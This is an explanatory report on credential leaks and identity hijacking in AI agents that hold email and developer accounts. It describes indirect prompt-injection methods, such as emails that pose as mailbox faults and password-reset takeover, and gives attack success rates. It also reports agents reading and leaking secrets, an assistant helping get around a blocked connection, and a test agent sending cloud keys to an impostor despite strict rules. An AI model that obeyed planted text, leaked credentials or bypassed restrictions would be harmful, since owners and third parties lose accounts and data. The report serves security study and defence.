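# Identity hijack and credential exposure in AI agents with email and developer accounts

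## What can someone do with an agent that holds your email and developer accounts?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send mail, run commands and edit code as well as answer questions. To do this on a real account, it needs a credential, which is anything that proves an identity to an online service, such as a password, key or token. The agent's owner is the person or organisation whose accounts it uses and whose instructions it should follow. Credential exposure occurs when a credential reaches a person or place that should not have it. An identity hijack occurs when someone other than the owner acts, or makes the agent act, under the owner's or the agent's identity. Both problems are older than language models, but agents make them harder because they routinely read text from strangers while they have access to the owner's credentials.

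The model acts on the accounts only indirectly, by writing requests in a fixed format, for example to send a message to a given address or run a command. The software around the model, called the harness, reads each request, decides whether the owner must approve it, attaches the credential and passes the request to the mail server or operating system. In many set-ups, the harness keeps the credential and the model never sees it. This gives some protection against leaks but none against misuse, because the harness attaches the credential to any request that its approval rules allow. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into perception, a reasoning core, memory and action through tools, and finds separate weaknesses in each part.

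### The credentials

Many services ask for a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone app. After login, the service gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends with every later request. Someone who copies the cookie can usually continue the session without the password or the second factor.

Programs mostly log in with credentials other than passwords. An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a program or a customer. A personal access token does the same job on code-hosting sites such as GitHub. The developer creates it on a settings page, and programs use it in place of her password. An agent that works with a mailbox usually gets two tokens after the owner clicks through a consent screen. The agent sends the access token with its requests to the mail service, and this token expires soon, often within an hour or so. The refresh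 token can last for months, and the agent uses it to get new access tokens. An SSH key is a pair of files that a developer uses to log in to servers and code hosts. The private half stays on her machine, which uses it to sign a challenge from the server.

Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, with no further proof of identity. Some providers have begun to tie tokens to their holder. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes access tokens cryptographically bound to the agent's own certificate, so a stolen copy should be useless elsewhere. An SSH private key never travels over the network, but anyone who copies the key file, and its passphrase if it has one, can log in as the developer.

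A scope is the list of actions and resources that a token permits, such as reading mail without sending it, or writing to only one repository. The service enforces the scope, so manipulating the agent can't make the token work outside it. But scopes are often broader than a task needs. Permission to read mail commonly covers the whole mailbox and can't be limited to the messages about one invoice, and permission to send mail covers any message.

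What someone can do with a token also depends on whose identity it carries. AWS's *Identity terminology*, a glossary for Amazon's cloud platform, distinguishes an agent that authenticates as itself, with no user involved, from one that gets a user's explicit permission to access their data in a service such as Google Calendar. A mail assistant normally works the second way, and the people who receive its messages see only the owner's address.

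### Why the mailbox comes first

Most online services let users who forget their password request a reset link by email, and many also email one-time login codes. These services in effect accept control of the mailbox as proof of identity, so anyone who can read the mailbox can take over many of the accounts registered to it, including accounts the owner never connected to the agent. Anyone who knows the address can request a reset link. The only hard step is reading the reply, which an agent with mail access can do. The agent can give someone else access to an account without revealing its own credential, by forwarding a single email with a six-digit code.

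Developer accounts come next. They hold private code, which is valuable in itself. They also hold build secrets, the credentials that automated jobs often need to reach a cloud server or a package registry. A code-hosting service runs these jobs, called CI workflows, when someone submits code, an issue or a comment, and a person who can change what a job runs can often get its secrets. The most serious risk is that developer accounts can publish software. If an attacker releases a new version of a package under the developer's name, everyone who installs it runs the attacker's code, so the damage spreads from the agent's owner to the package's users.

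### One stream of text, and a compiler at Tymshare

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, so that the agent follows them. It works because a language model receives the owner's request, the standing instructions from the agent's maker and the body of the email as one sequence of text. Markers can show where each part begins and ends, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong part, but neither guarantees that it won't. Programmers learned to fix a similar flaw in databases, SQL injection, by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a comparable fix.

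The person who wrote the email has no authority over the owner's mailbox, but the agent does. In computer security, a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and the staff gave it permission to write to files there so it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

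Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to want that. It could check for the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Much the same is true of agents. If an assistant can only summarise mail, a planted instruction can at worst make it produce a false summary. Once the assistant also has a tool for sending mail, a planted instruction can make it forward the mailbox to a stranger, even if its own instructions haven't changed.

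Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

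In one respect, the problem is harder to solve in an agent than in the compiler. Separate pieces of code wrote the compiler's statistics and debugging output, so the programmers knew which authority each piece should use and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. A language model has no separate lines of code for acting for the owner and acting on what an email said. A better token doesn't solve this. Amazon's platform issues one that records both the agent's identity and the user's, so that downstream services can take both into account, as AWS explains. When a planted email steers the agent, the token correctly identifies the agent and the user but doesn't record who wrote the email.

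Injection and the confused deputy are different things. Hardy's user supplied only a file name and injected no instruction, while an agent that holds no credentials can follow a planted instruction without lending anyone authority. Zhang and colleagues class injection as a threat to an agent's reasoning and confused-deputy attacks as a threat to its use of tools, and they note that a weakness at one level can set off an attack at the next. With a mail agent, the attacker's planted text usually introduces the instruction first, and the agent then uses its credentials to carry it out.

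### Leaked, misused or impersonated

When people say that an agent "was hacked", they may mean any of three outcomes, and the right response differs for each.

The agent may leak a token by printing it in a reply, posting it in a public comment or emailing it to someone. An attacker who obtains the token can then use it from their own machine, without the agent, until it expires or the owner revokes it. Revoking it stops further use unless the attacker has already used it to create another token.

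Credential misuse occurs when an agent uses a secret for something its owner did not authorise, even though the secret itself stays where it is. The service's log shows the right token coming from the right machine, so the activity looks normal. Replacing the token achieves little, because the harness will attach the new one to the next bad request. Misuse can also happen without an attacker, as when an agent finds a credential and uses it to go beyond its task.

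Someone can also pose as the owner by writing to the agent under her name, or from an account that resembles hers, so that the agent follows his orders as if they were hers. This works when the check on the sender's identity fails, and it may not involve any hidden instructions or stolen credentials.

An attack can use all of these in sequence. For example, an impostor asks the agent for a file, the agent fetches it with the owner's credential, and the file contains a password.

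### What counts as an identity hijack

"Identity hijack" has no settled definition. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes on software identities, notes that vendors define the related term "agent identity abuse" differently. The boundaries differ widely between two published schemes.

Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue in *Owner-Harm* that safety tests mostly measure whether an agent will help a criminal hurt other people, and neglect the harm an agent can do to whoever deployed it. They define the owner as the party that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for its actions. Owner-harm occurs when U(s′) < U(s₀) and at least one of the agent's actions was a cause of the change, where U is the owner's utility and s₀ and s′ are the states of affairs before and after the agent acted. This definition is very broad because it does not require the agent's action to be unauthorised,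 so a purchase that the owner approved and later regretted would satisfy it.

The eight categories are credential leak, infrastructure exposure, privacy exposure, "inner circle" leak (such as client lists and partner agreements), asset destruction, exfiltration via tools (moving data out through channels the agent may legitimately use), hijacking and unauthorised autonomy. A credential leak means that the agent sends out keys, tokens, cookies or passwords belonging or entrusted to the owner. Hijacking means that an adversary gains persistent control over the agent, using the owner's identity, credentials or access. An agent that forwards one batch of mail on a stranger's instruction and then returns to its normal work has not been hijacked in this sense, because the stranger's control did not persist.

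The line between credential leak and identity hijack is not sharp in practice. Zhang and Jiang sort the tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite that plants instructions in banking, travel, office and Slack data, and they count changing a bank password and bypassing two-factor login as credential leaks. Changing a password gives away the account but reveals no existing secret. Still, the distinction seems to reflect a real difference. On 300 harmful scenarios of their own, a filter that checked actions before they ran caught every credential leak but only 43.3% of hijackings. Adding a second check, which looked at file contents and sequences of actions, raised the share of hijackings caught to 93.3%. These figures deserve caution because the same author created the scenarios and tuned the system. On AgentDojo, which others built, the full system blocked none of the three tasks labelled as credential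 leaks.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, classifies agent risks by mechanism. OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, and the third entry, ASI03, is "Identity and Privilege Abuse". In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise it as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. In the slides *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), explains that ASI03 arises when an agent "inherits more authority than it should have", through cached credentials, inherited roles or permissions that pass from one agent to another by accident. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token and accidentally passes it during a handover to a second agent that should have had few rights. An attacker sends the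 second agent a crafted request, and it makes a private repository public or deletes it. Sotiropoulos calls the second agent a confused deputy.

An email that turns an agent against its owner belongs elsewhere in this list, under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". So OWASP keeps the word "hijack" for the agent's goals and "identity" for its inherited rights, while Zhang and Jiang's "hijacking" combines control of the agent with use of the owner's identity. On the published wording, some typical cases would sort roughly like this:

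| Case | Owner-Harm | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes the agent send out a token | Credential leak | ASI01; ASI03 if another agent then uses the token |
| A planted email makes the agent forward mail once | Privacy exposure or exfiltration via tools | ASI01 |
| False entries in the agent's memory keep it working for an attacker | Hijacking | ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning" |
| A token drifts to a weaker agent, which opens a private repository | Infrastructure or privacy exposure | ASI03 |

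Neither scheme has a separate category for someone who poses as the agent's owner. The closest case in ASI03, as described in *OWASP ASI03* by the security vendor PointGuard AI, is an attacker who registers a fake persona such as "Admin Helper" to inherit trust. The broad sense of identity hijack is more useful for an agent with a mailbox, because stealing the credential, steering the agent and impersonating the owner all end with someone else acting in the owner's name.

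### One mailbox, twelve repositories and a shell

The harm depends largely on what the agent has access to at the time, according to Adversa AI, another vendor, which says this of both goal hijacks and tool misuse. Suppose a freelance developer sets up an assistant that can read and send email from her one mailbox. It also has a GitHub token for twelve repositories, eleven private and one public, which lets it read and write code, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Finally, it has a shell, which runs typed commands on her laptop under her own user account.

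1. Permission to read mail reaches every message in the mailbox, old ones included, with the contracts, the invoices and any password that a client once sent her in a hurry.
2. Permission to send reaches everyone who trusts her address. Mail from the agent passes the usual checks against forged senders, because it does come from her account.
3. Reading also reaches accounts outside the set-up, by way of reset links: her web host, her domain registrar, the registry where she publishes packages, a shop that has her card on file. Someone requests the reset, the link arrives, the agent passes it on, and he chooses the new password.
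4. The GitHub token reaches the code in the eleven private repositories and its full history. A key that she deleted from a file two years ago is probably still there in an earlier version.
5. Permission to write code reaches the CI workflows. If a build job runs a script from the repository, whoever changes the script changes what runs alongside the job's secrets.
6. The public repository is open in both directions. Any stranger can file an issue there for the agent to read, and the whole internet can read whatever the agent posts.
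7. The shell reaches every file that her user account can open. On a developer's laptop these may well include SSH keys, configuration files with cloud credentials, browser session data and the harness's own stored tokens.

The agent can use the shell to get around many of the limits she set elsewhere. She restricted the GitHub token to twelve repositories, but an SSH key on the same laptop may give the agent access to every repository she can reach.

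The two tokens do not allow everything. Read-and-send access does not include deleting, so when a service emails her to confirm that her password has changed, the notice stays in her inbox for her to find. The mail token cannot change the mailbox's own password. An account with an authenticator app or a hardware key should stay protected after an emailed password reset, unless its recovery procedure also falls back on email. Making a private repository public, as in Sotiropoulos's example, requires a repository administration permission that her GitHub token lacks.

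## How do agents expose secrets when nobody is attacking them?

An agent can leak a credential during ordinary work. It reads a password because the task requires one, and the harness saves copies of what the agent read and ran. Most copies stay on the owner's machine or go to the company that runs the model. Some become public, usually when someone publishes the folder that contains them.

### Where an agent finds secrets

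Developers try to keep secrets out of their code by putting them in environment variables, named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. A program normally passes its variables to every program it launches, so an agent started from a developer's terminal receives the developer's variables, and so does each command the agent runs. Some harnesses remove the secrets before running a command, but the agent can sometimes still read them another way. Microsoft (2026) found that the GitHub version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still open a system file that lists the same variables. Anthropic has since blocked this.

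Exposed secrets often come from a plain-text configuration file in the project folder, which any program running under the developer's account can open. Agents have added new files of this kind. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, uses a file that lists the tools, and popular set-up guides show users how to paste an API key into it. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the security company GitGuardian counted 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Coding agents also read a file describing the project's conventions at the start of every session. Developers put secrets in these files too, according to a study by the security vendor Radware, *The New .env*. The harness then sends those secrets to the model each session.

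One secret usually sits in several places on a machine. GitGuardian analyzed files that Shai-Hulud 2, an attack through malicious software packages, stole from thousands of machines. It found 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 of them. At least 3,760 were still valid, and each of these appeared in about eight locations on the same machine. More than half of the machines were build servers, so the sample doesn't represent typical laptops. GitGuardian thinks the count is low, partly because the malware skipped the folders where agents keep their memory.

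### Ten sessions with one file

A model's context is all the text it receives with a request. When an agent opens a file, the harness adds the contents to the context and, unless the model runs on the owner's hardware, sends them to an outside provider. The contract determines how long the provider keeps them and which of its staff can see them. The agent can also copy a secret from the context into anything it writes, such as a reply or a commit. In a test by the identity company Okta, an agent entered a secret into a web form.

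TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported a case described by NordLayer, which sells security software to businesses. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in an environment file, which also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only the GitLab token but read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output… I'd rotate them".

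Nothing removed the file's other secrets before its contents reached the model. The project's instructions carried over between sessions and sent the assistant back to the same file, so Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer is only partly right to blame the repetition on agents' failure to retain rules between sessions.

In NordLayer's other incident, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation site, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block it. The employee asked whether a new API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The company had restricted the MCP connection but left the pages accessible through the API. TechRadar presents this as an agent getting around corporate protections, although the employee suggested using the token.

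Neither account names the company involved, so outsiders can't check them. NordLayer observed the incidents through AI Scout, its own new monitoring product, and Noreika is NordLayer's vice-president of product research and development, as TechRadar's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* notes. The first case is still easy to believe, because file-reading tools normally read whole files.

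### What the harness writes down

The harness also puts secrets back on the disk. It usually saves a transcript of each session, including command output, so that the owner can resume the work. Many agents also keep memory files with notes for later sessions, and a note about how to connect to the database may well include the password. Any program running under the owner's account can read these files. When an agent runs in a CI workflow, its output goes into the job's log, and if the repository is public, anyone with an account on the code host can usually read that log. Code hosts mask the secrets that the owner registered with them, but a password that the agent found in a file probably isn't registered.

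Transcripts and memory files mostly become public when someone uploads a folder containing them. Apiiro, an application security company, found secrets in chat transcripts, memory files and deployment notes that developers had committed to GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. In early 2026 GitGuardian detected more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant then called Moltbot. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's corporate documentation. Add-on skills can also leak secrets, and agents sometimes publish private material themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes one such case.

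### "Yes, and don't ask again"

The best-documented leak of this kind comes from saved approvals. Claude Code prompts the developer for approval before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in the project folder, in a file called .claude/settings.local.json. Some rules are patterns, such as one that covers any run of the project's tests. Others record the exact command in plain text, including any password in it. Apiiro reproduced this with two of Anthropic's current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to Claude Code rather than to the model, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*.

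Claude Code's settings file is supposed to stay on the developer's laptop. Git, the program that tracks versions of code, skips any file on an exclusion list, and Claude Code adds its settings file to one. But GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that Claude Code uses the developer's personal list, which covers one machine, and not the list shared with the project. Apiiro names three situations in which this fails: the folder becomes a repository only later, the project is copied to another machine, or someone has already committed the file.

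Suppose the freelance developer from the earlier example tries Claude Code on a new laptop, in a folder that is not yet a repository. The agent reads a client's database password from a configuration file and writes it into a command. She approves the command permanently, and the harness saves it, password included, in a file she never opens. A week later she turns the folder into a public repository and tells the agent to commit everything, which puts the password online. A security practitioner writing at ironPeak had a similar experience. After approving prompts at a half-second glance, the writer noticed the same kind of file in a repository, containing database passwords and API keys.

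Apiiro searched public GitHub between 1 and 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. The 1,379 distinct secrets included 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers (some with full administrator rights) and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected, and one file contained the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

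News reports often lead with a larger result, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. According to iTnews, Apiiro reached it by adding saved transcripts, older versions of the file, and a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose. The larger total can therefore include repositories whose owners have deleted the file, which the smaller total leaves out. Cybernews gives both 1,994 and 1,105 repositories. The second number seems to belong to the narrower search, since 1,122 files would fit into 1,105 repositories if a few held more than one.

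In 539 of those 1,105 repositories, Claude was listed as co-author of a commit that changed the file, so the agent took part in nearly half the cases. The listing doesn't show whether the agent or the developer chose to include the file, or whether that commit added the secret.

### Four counts of one file

Two other companies have searched for secrets in the same settings file. GitGuardian published its count on 9 November 2026, as reported in Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). In April, Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, searched npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) gives the results.

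| Count | Material searched | Result | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, narrow | Copies of the file on public GitHub, 1–3 November 2026 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files | Not tested |
| Apiiro, wide | The same, plus old versions, shared settings and transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories | Not tested |
| GitGuardian | Everything pushed to public GitHub, January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 secrets in 23,276 repositories | 5,343 worked when found |
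| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages, of which 428 contained the file | 33 files in 30 packages | Described as live |

GitGuardian's total is about twelve times Apiiro's wider total. The main reason seems to be that GitGuardian's includes material that owners have since taken down. The companies may also differ in what they count as a secret. Apiiro identified secrets by format and context and did not test any of the credentials, though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

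Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, according to GitGuardian. The company does not know why they fell and refers the question to Anthropic. Claude Code was still saving secrets when Apiiro tested it.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro on Hacker News. He wrote that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands and that his team was looking at ways to prevent the leak. He also argued that people must have made the exposed copies by hand, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when creating it. Infobae reports that GitGuardian disputes this. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt produces, which is good evidence that the software wrote the rules. Apiiro's three situations could explain how the files then ended up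 in Git despite the exclusion, without anyone having made one by hand. Cherny recommended auto mode, which spares developers from maintaining lists of allowed commands, but he agreed when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur there.

All three companies sell products against leaks like these, so they have a reason to publish large numbers, but readers can check much of this without them. Anyone with Claude Code can approve a harmless command containing a made-up password, then check the file for it. Users had been reporting the problem publicly since August 2025. The exposed files are on public sites, and ironPeak has a free, open-source scanner that searches for them, including in a repository's history.

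Deleting the file does not end the exposure, because Git's history, other people's copies and published packages keep the old contents. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from these files in public images on Docker Hub, where developers share ready-to-run software. One token appeared in 559 versions of a single image. The owner has to replace the credential, but many never do. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

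### Passwords that look like words

Many developers scan their code for secrets before they publish it. Apiiro tried two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on its 1,122 files. iTnews reports that gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither flagged 215. The two tools therefore overlapped on only 300 flagged files, and each missed hundreds that the other caught.

Scanners work best on credentials with a recognisable format, such as the fixed prefix that many services put at the start of their tokens. For strings without a known prefix, a scanner can measure how random the characters look, usually with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the string that each character makes up. A random token of forty letters and digits scores about 4.8 bits per character, while "summer2024" scores 2.9. Length also limits the score, so a ten-character password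 can't score above 3.3 even if every character is random. A scanner with a threshold low enough to catch such passwords would also flag many ordinary words and file names.

In source code, a label such as "password" followed by an equals sign is a strong clue that a password comes next. In a saved command, the password may instead follow a short option of a database program, and the whole command is itself a piece of text inside a settings file. Apiiro's report, which Cybernews quotes, describes a password in that position as "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". The agent contributes to the exposure by writing the password into the command. It could refer to an environment variable by name, and the saved rule would then contain only that name.

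### Do agents leak more than people do?

GitGuardian found that in 2025, 3.2% of public GitHub commits (recorded sets of changes to a repository) co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all 1.94 billion public commits. This is GitGuardian's most quoted figure on this question, but outsiders would find it hard to reproduce because it depends on the company's own detectors and on scanning nearly all of public GitHub.

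Claude Code's rate of exposed secrets peaked in August at 31 per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people. By December it had fallen to 13, level with the rate for people. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of a new Claude model in late September, but better habits or tools around the model could also explain it.

The monthly figures don't fit the annual one. The annual rate of 3.2% means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is more than in the worst month, and a yearly average can't exceed its worst month. Claude Code's commits were also concentrated late in the year, with 2.16 million in December against 22 in January, so the low December rate should have made the average much lower. GitGuardian must have counted the two differently. The monthly figures are at least comparable with each other, and they end with no gap.

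Commit size may account for much of the doubling. From April, Claude Code's commits were on average about twice as long as other commits. If the chance of a leak rose in proportion to length, a commit twice as long would leak 3.0% of the time, even if secrets were handled with equal care. The reported rate is 3.2%, but this is only a rough check because secrets are not spread evenly through code.

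The developers being compared also differ. GitHub gained more than five million active developers in 2025, and GitGuardian observes that those who start with AI-assisted coding favour ready-made hosted services, which come with keys they have to keep secret. A beginner with five such keys might leak them just as often without an agent. GitGuardian also identifies Claude Code's commits by their co-author line, which a developer can remove. The 1.5% figure covers all public commits, including those written with other AI tools. Following the same developers before and after they adopted an agent would avoid most of these problems.

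GitGuardian (2026) warns against treating the gap as a failure of the tool, since developers still decide what gets pushed. That holds for a developer who reads the list of files before publishing them, but it is less convincing for the settings file. There, the harness wrote down the secret, the exclusion that should have kept it from being published didn't apply, and in nearly half of Apiiro's cases the agent contributed to a commit that changed the file. The developer approved the command, but the prompt asked whether to run it again, and she may not have known that her answer would store the password.

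## How can an incoming email turn the agent against its owner?

Anyone who knows an email address can send text to the agent that reads that mailbox. If the agent follows the text as an instruction, it can search the owner's mail and send out what it finds, while the owner sees only the summary she asked for. Researchers have turned commercial assistants from Microsoft and OpenAI against their users in this way.

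### From a morning summary to an outgoing message

The freelance developer from the earlier example has an assistant that reads and sends mail from her one mailbox. A stranger emails her about a possible job and includes a few sentences meant for the assistant. He may have used formatting to hide them from her. Her mail provider checks for forged senders, known malicious links and wording typical of fraud. The stranger writes from his own address and includes no link, so the email reaches her inbox.

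The next morning she asks for a summary of her new mail. The harness fetches the messages and adds them to the model's context next to her request. It could first strip out invisible text or hold back mail from unknown senders, but the second filter would also hold back mail from a freelancer's new clients. Once the stranger's email is in the context, only the model's training can stop it from carrying out the email's instructions instead of summarising them.

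Suppose the training fails, and the model asks the harness to search the mailbox for passwords. The developer's token permits the search, and many harnesses let an agent read without asking. A harness could stop this step by comparing the search with her request, since summarizing this morning's mail doesn't require searching years of old messages. The model then writes an email to the stranger with the results. The harness could require her approval for any message to an address she has never written to. If she has turned approvals off because they keep interrupting her, the harness sends the email from her account and the agent then finishes the summary.

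The attack works only if the agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send data out. A mail assistant can do all three by design. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

### Sixty-three email applications

One group of researchers has measured how often the model's training fails, in work they first released in July 2025 and have since largely rewritten. For the latest version, they built test agents on four popular software frameworks and ran them with six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each attack had one of four goals: obtaining private mail, sending phishing messages to the owner's contacts, giving the owner a false answer, or tampering with the mailbox. They ran 20 attacks per goal against each model, 480 in all, and counted an attack as a success only if the agent did what the attacker wanted.

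Simple commands that openly told the agent to drop its task and do something else succeeded in 4.6% to 8.1% of attempts. The researchers' own method, which used emails that posed as information about the mailbox itself, succeeded in 73.5%. These emails reported a nonexistent technical problem and presented the attacker's goal as the fix.

An email that openly gives the agent a command conflicts with the owner's request, and developers have trained models to favour the owner. A false report that the mailbox is faulty avoids this conflict, because repairing a faulty mailbox would be part of doing what the owner asked. Two annotators read the models' visible reasoning in all 353 successful attacks and found that each time the model accepted the problem as real, concluded that it blocked the task, and took the attacker's action to continue. Visible reasoning is not always a reliable record of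 why a model acted, so a second experiment provides better evidence. The attack's success rate fell to 23.1% when the researchers removed the false report but kept the rest of the email's argument, and to 40.4% when they kept the report but removed the argument linking it to the action.

The agents' tools checked that each request was well formed and that the agent had permission to make it. They didn't check whether the mailbox was in the condition the email described, although this information was available from the mail provider. With general warnings added to the prompt, the attack's success rate was still above 71%. The researchers then built a guard that looked up the mailbox's actual condition and checked whether the proposed action fitted the owner's task. The guard stopped all 480 attacks, but it was designed against the researchers' own attack, and an email with a different pretext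 might get past it.

They also tested 63 email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and AI software. They ran each one on Gmail with all six models, and tried compatible ones on ten mail services with GPT-5.2. They kept attacking each combination until an attack worked, and all 870 eventually leaked made-up private mail. The 378 Gmail combinations took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts succeeded, compared with 76.7% for the same goal on the test agents. Attacks took an average of 2.4 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.4 against DeepSeek-V3.2. That difference offers the owner little protection, because an attacker can easily send a second email.

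The result doesn't directly cover the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into their own mail products. It is also hard for outsiders to check because the researchers withheld identifying details. They notified 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk, but the flaws remained unfixed at publication.

The first version described a different attack, "Email Agent Hijacking", and people who cite the work may mean either one.

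| | First version (2025) | Latest version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Commands that override the agent's instructions | False information about the mailbox |
| Models | 12, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Controlled attacks | 1,920 | 480 |
| Success rate | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| Applications | 63 agents of all kinds, 22 of them with email | 63 email agents |

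In the first version, commands that overrode the agent's instructions worked about two-thirds of the time. In the latest, simple open commands worked less than a tenth of the time. Newer models probably explain part of the drop, but the attacks also differed. The first version's commands were wrapped in a deceptive story and improved by a language model, while the simplest attacks in the latest version used fixed templates.

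### What the standing instructions change

An agent also has a system prompt, the standing instructions that describe its role and priorities. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tests how much these instructions affect an email agent's judgement. It ran each of 11 models with each of 10 system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing messages with real malicious links. The model had to either go ahead with the link in each email or block it, which produced 220,000 verdicts. The phishing emails were written to deceive people and contained no instructions for the agent, so the test does not measure how well an agent resists planted commands.

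GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, let through less than 1% of phishing emails when its prompt put security first. It let through 97% when the prompt made it an executive assistant whose main concern was to avoid delays, which is a natural thing to want from a mail agent. Averaged over all the models, the rates were 7% and 55%. However, the security-first prompt also blocked 57% of legitimate mail, so a freelancer who relied on email from clients would soon change it.

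Litvak then tried a more specific rule, which told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate mail. But an attacker can pass this check by registering a domain for about ten dollars a year and using it for both the sender address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of 73 emails built this way. Across all the models, 43.1% of these emails were caught with the rule, compared with 81.2% with a minimal prompt that didn't mention domains.

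The rule made the models worse at detecting this kind of phishing. They compared the domains correctly but gave the match too much weight, sometimes after noticing something else that looked wrong. Litvak reports that 98% of the longer explanations for these mistakes cited the matching domains, but the paper's breakdown puts the figure at 65%. The higher figure may include vaguer statements, such as that the model saw no red flags.

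The low false-alarm rate also depends on the test set, in which 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains. Real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video calls on other sites. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails of that kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them.

### A request from "Dan"

Strict instructions can fail even when they cover the exact situation. In the best-known example, an email agent sent cloud keys to an outside address during a test. Varonis, which sells data security, first reported the test in *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026). It used OpenClaw to set up an agent called Pinchy and connected it to a Gmail inbox full of invented business data. It tested the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, using both generic instructions and strict ones that told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

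In the first test, an attacker posing as the team lead "Dan" emailed from an outside Gmail account. Claiming an emergency, he asked for access to the staging environment, a test copy of the company's live system. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent him Amazon cloud keys, database passwords and SSH login details in plain text. It did this under both sets of instructions, and afterwards acknowledged that it had broken the rule.

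Varonis blames the urgency of the request, but the second test suggests that urgency is only part of the explanation. In that test, the attacker casually asked for the week's customer export so that he could work on a presentation from home. Pinchy sent him a file on 247 customers, again under both sets of instructions. In both tests, the agent had to do the identity check itself. The harness could have compared the sender's address with Dan's real one and refused to send credentials if they differed. A later section covers the larger problem of how an agent can establish who is writing to it.

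Pinchy did better with suspicious websites. In one test, the attackers registered a malicious application with Google and asked the agent to grant it access to the account. Pinchy examined where the request led and stopped before consenting. In another, it received a link to a fake gift card. It blocked the page under the strict instructions, but under the generic ones it opened the page, typed in made-up credentials, and recognised the fraud only when the site rejected them.

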